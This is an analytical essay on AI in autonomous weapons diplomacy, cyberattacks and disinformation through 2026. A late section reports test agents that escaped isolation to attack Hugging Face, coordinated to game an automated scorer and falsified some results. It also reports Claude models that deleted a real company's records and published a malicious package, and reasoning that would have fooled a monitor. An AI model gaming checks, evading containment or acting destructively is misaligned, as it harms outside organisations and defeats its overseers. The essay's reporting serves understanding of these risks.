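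Verification is a harder problem for the advocates. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ in their software, which an army could change after the inspectors leave. Few governments would let foreigners read the code. Advocates can point to the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which states have largely respected even though it has no inspectorate. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, while drones that keep flying through jamming are extremely useful to them.

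Some of the proposed rules would be easier to check than others. Investigators could sometimes tell from the wreckage and location of a strike that a drone had hunted people in a town, but they could seldom tell whether an officer had exercised enough judgment before a launch unless the treaty required armies to keep records and hand them over.

Some countries might never join a ban. Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an early statement of the sceptics' case, predicts that a global ban would not stop the states whose acquisition of the weapons would be most dangerous. It recommends adapting existing law through shared standards and best practices. Advocates reply that the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines made the weapon disreputable and shrank the trade in it, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. That was a good answer for many years, but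 in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which suggests that such a norm is weakest where war is most likely.

### The American declaration

The United States offered a voluntary alternative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, test them thoroughly, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Much of it resembles what Directive 3000.09 already required of the Pentagon, so the United States had to change little to follow it.

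The declaration overlaps with Imbrie and Kania's ideas about testing, but it is meant to bring together states willing to sign, most of them friendly to Washington, whereas Imbrie and Kania wanted to talk to the rivals who would not sign.

| | Two-tier treaty, ICRC version | Imbrie and Kania's measures | US political declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people | Nothing | Nothing that existing law allows |
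| Does it bind? | Yes, for states that join | No | No |
| Who must take part | As many states as possible, ideally including the military powers | The United States, China and Russia | Any willing state |
| How others check compliance | Unsettled | Dialogue and shared testing methods | They cannot, as each state reviews itself |

### Geneva, 2014–2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon. The talks began as informal meetings of experts, and governments set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

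Since 2023 the group's mandate had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. In September 2025 the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 42 states that were ready to go further and negotiate on the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026 it counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the 128 whose consent a treaty would need.

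The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting transcribed by the UN (2026). A week earlier, the ICRC (2026) had said that the draft captured much of the discussion but would need several more elements to become an adequate treaty. In a separate working paper, the ICRC (2026) set out one of the additions it wanted, a prohibition on systems that target people directly. The advocates' most important rule was therefore still in dispute when the bargaining over a treaty began.

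In October seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due by the end, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

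The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on the 21st. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by a newsletter writer whose sympathies are plainly with the treaty's supporters. It traces how the wording changed:

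| Time | Proposed task for the experts |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
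| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, and he describes both weakening the text during the week. In his account of the last few hours, however, only Russia was still refusing. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and the majority gave up both.

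The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the attention it received suggests. In 2019, on a proposal from Russia itself, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. But that committee was told to produce a convention and could vote if consensus failed. The experts on autonomous weapons have to produce an "instrument" whose legal force is undecided, and any party can block them.

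Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, was more hopeful. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he said that the next two years should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. This resembled the two tiers, though the wording for them had been removed from the mandate hours earlier. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. On 24 November, five weeks before the deadline that she and Guterres had set, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

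### A treaty without the powers, or talks with them

Supporters of a treaty can spend two more years in the CCW talks in Geneva, where Russia and the United States will keep their vetoes, or negotiate elsewhere. Løvold thinks serious states will now have to leave the Geneva talks. States negotiated the mine treaty outside the CCW after it had produced only weak rules on mines. A treaty outside the CCW could include the ICRC's full list of prohibitions, but it would probably start without the countries that build the most capable weapons. It could still put pressure on their suppliers and on allies that fight beside them, though it would do little for soldiers in Ukraine.

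Imbrie and Kania's approach looks somewhat better after the conference, since it needs only a few governments and no treaty. There has also been a modest success of the kind they had in mind. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even the disappointing Geneva process has achieved part of their first step, because 128 states, including Russia, now share a description of the weapons they are arguing about. The later steps look much harder because they would require armies to discuss how their systems fail. A government that would not accept the word "negotiate" is unlikely to volunteer that information while it is using those systems in a war.

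## AI in hacking and disinformation: the forecasts and what followed, 2016–2026

Software chose its own targets in cyber operations long before drones did. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, disabled more than 2,000 machines in 15 hours with nobody steering it. "Hacking" therefore deals with a field that already had plenty of automation. Voorhees names four things that Buchanan and Imbrie show attackers can do with AI, and Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a CSET report, explain how each of them works:

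- **Finding flaws.** A program called a fuzzer feeds odd inputs to a piece of software and records which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a flaw. Machine learning can steer the search towards the more promising inputs.
- **Automating attacks.** An intruder has to pick a victim, get in, move from machine to machine and then steal or destroy something. Software can take over some or all of these steps.
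- **Deceiving defenders.** AI can imitate a colleague's writing style in a fake email, or make an intruder's traffic look like ordinary office traffic.
- **Attacking machine learning itself.** Many defenders rely on classifiers that learn to tell harmful activity from normal activity. An attacker can tamper with the training data, or disguise the activity slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

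### What seemed feasible in 2020

The CSET report, subtitled "Hype and Reality", mainly concluded that most attackers had no obvious need for machine learning because their existing tools worked so well. NotPetya, the Russian attack that did billions of dollars of damage in 2017, used a common password-stealing tool and a publicly known flaw. In 2015 Russian hackers blacked out part of Ukraine by clicking through the grid's controls by hand, with a separate operator for each substation. A year later they had a program that could find the circuit breakers and switch them off without an operator, and it didn't use machine learning either.

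Buchanan and colleagues also saw three obstacles. An attacker needs data about a network to train a system to break into it, but usually has to break in to get that data, and by then has less use for the system. Machine-learning systems are easy to fool. And few people understood both machine learning and hacking. The researchers expected the earliest gains in spearphishing, the sending of tailored messages that trick people into opening something harmful. In a 2016 experiment, a program wrote tweets aimed at particular users, and 66% of a small sample clicked on its harmless link. In a 2018 trial, 20% did.

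For the longer term, they singled out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They called it a possible "game changer" and thought it unwise to rule out a usable system within a few years.

The report forecast the direction well but gave less attention to language models, the route by which the technology arrived. It discussed GPT-3 mainly as a tool for writing fake emails. GPT-3's successors learned programming and networking from public text, and their developers then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Such a model applies general knowledge to a network it has never encountered, so the attacker no longer needs the victim's data first. The attacker also doesn't need to know much about machine learning, because the AI company has already trained the model.

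### Finding and fixing flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has held two public contests that make the progress fairly easy to follow. At the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven teams entered programs that had to find and repair flaws with no human help. According to *DARPA*, the Defense Department's account of the event, the programs ran only on a very simple research operating system, and the flaws were less complex than those in real software. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a human version of the contest and "got trounced", according to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*. Schneier's *AIs as Computer Hackers* notes that none of the seven teams used modern machine learning.

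Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in 2023, while in government, he was "a big advocate" of repeating the experiment with machine learning. The resulting AI Cyber Challenge required fully autonomous systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results. The figures for the semifinal come from DARPA (2024) and those for the final from DARPA's announcement a year later.

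| Stage | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws patched | Real flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 22 | 15 | 1 |
| Final, August 2025 | 54 | 43 | 18 |

According to a DARPA podcast, the organisers hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code for the final. The systems found 77% of them and patched 61%, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. Those 18 are better evidence that the systems are useful outside a contest, though there is no way to tell how many other real flaws they missed.

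Google was meanwhile looking for flaws in software already in use. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the company's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in October 2024, and that the developers fixed it the same day. In 2025 Big Sleep helped to find another SQLite flaw, a zero-day vulnerability known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Google Cloud credits both the agent and human threat intelligence, which had picked up signs of the coming attack. This result is stronger than the first because it almost certainly prevented an intrusion.

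### Attacks that mostly run themselves

Tools that find flaws for defenders also find them for attackers, who were automating the rest of their work too. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI (Smith, 2025). The company attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and estimated that its own model, Claude, had done 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 organisations, while people made a few important decisions in each case.

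Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think-tank memo, calls the operation the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself, but notes that the operation's impact is unknown.

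Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the software stole. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. In another case, a criminal took about three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems.

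The 2020 report describes Chinese hackers who broke into networks holding the plans of the C-17, an American cargo aircraft, but did not know which files mattered. They sent lists of thousands of file names to an aviation expert in Canada, who marked the valuable ones by hand. By contrast, the Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes.

Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it can observe only attackers who use Claude. The trend is still hard to dispute, particularly since none of the hackers had used the company's strongest models. The finding also counts against one of the 2020 report's conclusions, that machine learning might favour already powerful states and organisations. Buchanan and his co-authors also wrote that novices might soon get easy tools, and that part of the forecast came true.

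### Offence, defence and the transition

In 2020 Buchanan and colleagues wrote that the question of whether machine learning would help attackers or defenders was "almost certainly far too broad to be useful", because the answer would depend on who had the money and skill to use it. By late 2025 Buchanan had a more definite view. He told ChinaTalk that he was "cautiously optimistic" that defence could come out ahead after "a substantial transition period". He argued that a developer with a machine that spots every flaw could run it before releasing a program, leaving attackers little to find. In the same interview he disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cyber companies, and said he had played no part in Anthropic's report on the Chinese operation. Companies that sell AI benefit from the belief that more of it will make everyone safer, but readers can assess his argument without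 relying on his word.

The transition could be unpleasant for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear. On average,

known flaws still open = flaws found per week × weeks taken to fix each one

Suppose an organisation learns of 10 flaws a week in its software and takes six weeks to fix each, so that 60 are open at any time. AI then triples the number found to 30 a week and halves the repair time to three weeks, which raises the number of open flaws to 90. Discoveries might fall to five a week, and open flaws to 15, only later, when developers have cleaned up old code and release better new code. These figures are invented, but the number of open flaws rises whenever discovery speeds up more than repair.

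DARPA's 45 minutes covers only part of the repair, because someone still has to test the patch and install it on every affected machine. A hospital or power company may be reluctant to interrupt its work for this. NotPetya spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already issued a patch for, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have stopped it. Buchanan acknowledges that best practices would prevent much of the trouble if enough people followed them.

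CNAS (2025) concluded that AI had, on balance, helped defenders so far, but that policymakers should not count on this continuing. One reason it gave is that if the best models are expensive to run, an attacker can spend its whole budget on one valuable target, while a defender has to spread its budget over everything it protects. CNAS also worried that fully automated attacks would run at machine speed, putting the same pressure on human defenders that faster targeting puts on officers.

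Voorhees's main complaint about "Hacking" is that Buchanan and Imbrie linger on offence. A cyber analyst himself, he concedes that much of what people call AI in cyber defence is hype, but he says defenders were doing more with AI than the book describes and the growing volume of data was making it a necessity. Ringquist read the same material more generously and thought that leaders could learn from it how to structure their defences.

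Voorhees seems to be right about the balance, and Buchanan's other work supports him. The 2020 report says that defenders have an advantage in data because they can study their own networks freely. Musser and Garriott thank Buchanan for his comments in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2021), CSET's companion report on defence. In 2025 Buchanan said that machine learning was even more fundamental to defence than to offence, since it already does much of the sorting in spam filters and intrusion detection. He plainly knew the defensive side well, but a reader who had only the book, if Voorhees describes it fairly, might have expected AI to favour attackers more than it did in the next three years. The cases from 2026 make the book's emphasis look better than it did in 2025.

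### Test agents that entered real systems

In 2026, some of the most serious intrusions had no human attacker. In July, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, agents that it meant to keep isolated broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

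One of those firms, the evaluator METR, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. The investigators had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading and describe those tools as often unreliable, so the exact numbers should be treated with some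 caution.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In each, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected. The models entered real organisations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records. In its September assessment, Anthropic gave two causes besides the faulty set-up: the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no cooperation between agents.

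Buchanan and Imbrie anticipated much of this in their account of how AI fails. The Hugging Face attack is specification gaming on a large scale, because the agents pursued a passing score while OpenAI wanted to measure their skill. Brittleness fits Anthropic's cases, because the company had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

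The New Fire compares opaque AI to a lazy schoolchild who does not show their work. Claude Mythos 5 was opaque even though it wrote out its reasoning at length, repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after staff reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the target was real. The model usually went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The written reasoning was so persuasive that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would also have wrongly accepted it.

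The authors' published examples also leave out failure by a highly capable system. Their medical programs performed worse than they appeared to, but OpenAI's agents were good at hacking and divided the work among hundreds of copies. Better performance makes this kind of failure more dangerous. It can also go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January, and the company didn't find it until August. An army that rehearses a cyber operation on a replica of an enemy's network would face the same danger if somebody left a connection open, and the enemy might not believe it was an accident.

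Newer models do somewhat better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply outside a simulation.

### Producing text, reaching people and changing minds

A disinformation campaign needs a message, a way to reach people, and some effect on what they think or do. When "Lying" appeared, AI had begun to make the text easy to produce, but the evidence since then suggests that reaching people and influencing them are harder.

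Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova had tested the text in 2021, in CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They gave GPT-3 six tasks that propagandists perform:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeating a theme in many short messages | Excellent with little human help |
| Writing a story from a headline | Good, and consistent after extra training |
| Rewriting news with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
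| Inventing conspiracy theories | Imitated the style easily, with unknown effect on believers |
| Dividing groups by race or religion | Credible within minutes when a person helped |
| Changing people's views | Shifted survey answers when a person selected the messages |

The survey covered 1,171 Americans, according to IFLScience. After people read five short messages against sanctions on China, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. However, doubling a small share may involve few people, and these participants had agreed to read the messages. A survey also cannot show whether the change would last. Buchanan told Axios (*The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, 2021) that the system's real power lay in scale, because operators could try many variants. The study concluded that no existing system could replace all of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that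 interfered in the 2016 American election.

Spreading machine-written disinformation was harder than generating it. In their conference talk *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser estimated that one short post from GPT-3 would cost about two cents. Supplying 1% of the posts on a network with 850 million posts a day would take 8.5 million posts daily, or about $65 million a year. A government could afford that, but it would also need some 350,000 accounts, each posting once an hour without attracting attention. The CSET study therefore advised defenders to look for fake accounts rather than try to recognise machine-written text.

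Later experiments confirmed that AI-written propaganda persuades readers. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles by GPT-3 with real propaganda from Russia and Iran. About 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

In a much larger study, published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Persuasion through conversation was a bigger advance than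 slightly better propaganda articles, because a model can answer each person's objections.

Real campaigns have had less success. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel, had used its models to write or translate comments and articles. None seemed to have gained a significantly larger audience from using them. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. After it began rewriting articles with AI, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found the new articles about as persuasive as the old. Propagandists were still using AI in 2026, and Anthropic said the users it had cut off included state propaganda institutions.

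The advice to hunt for fake accounts therefore still makes sense for posts and articles, but it would do little against persuasion in private conversation. The Science study recruited people to talk to its chatbots, whereas a foreign propagandist would have to attract them some other way. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience and needs no fake accounts.
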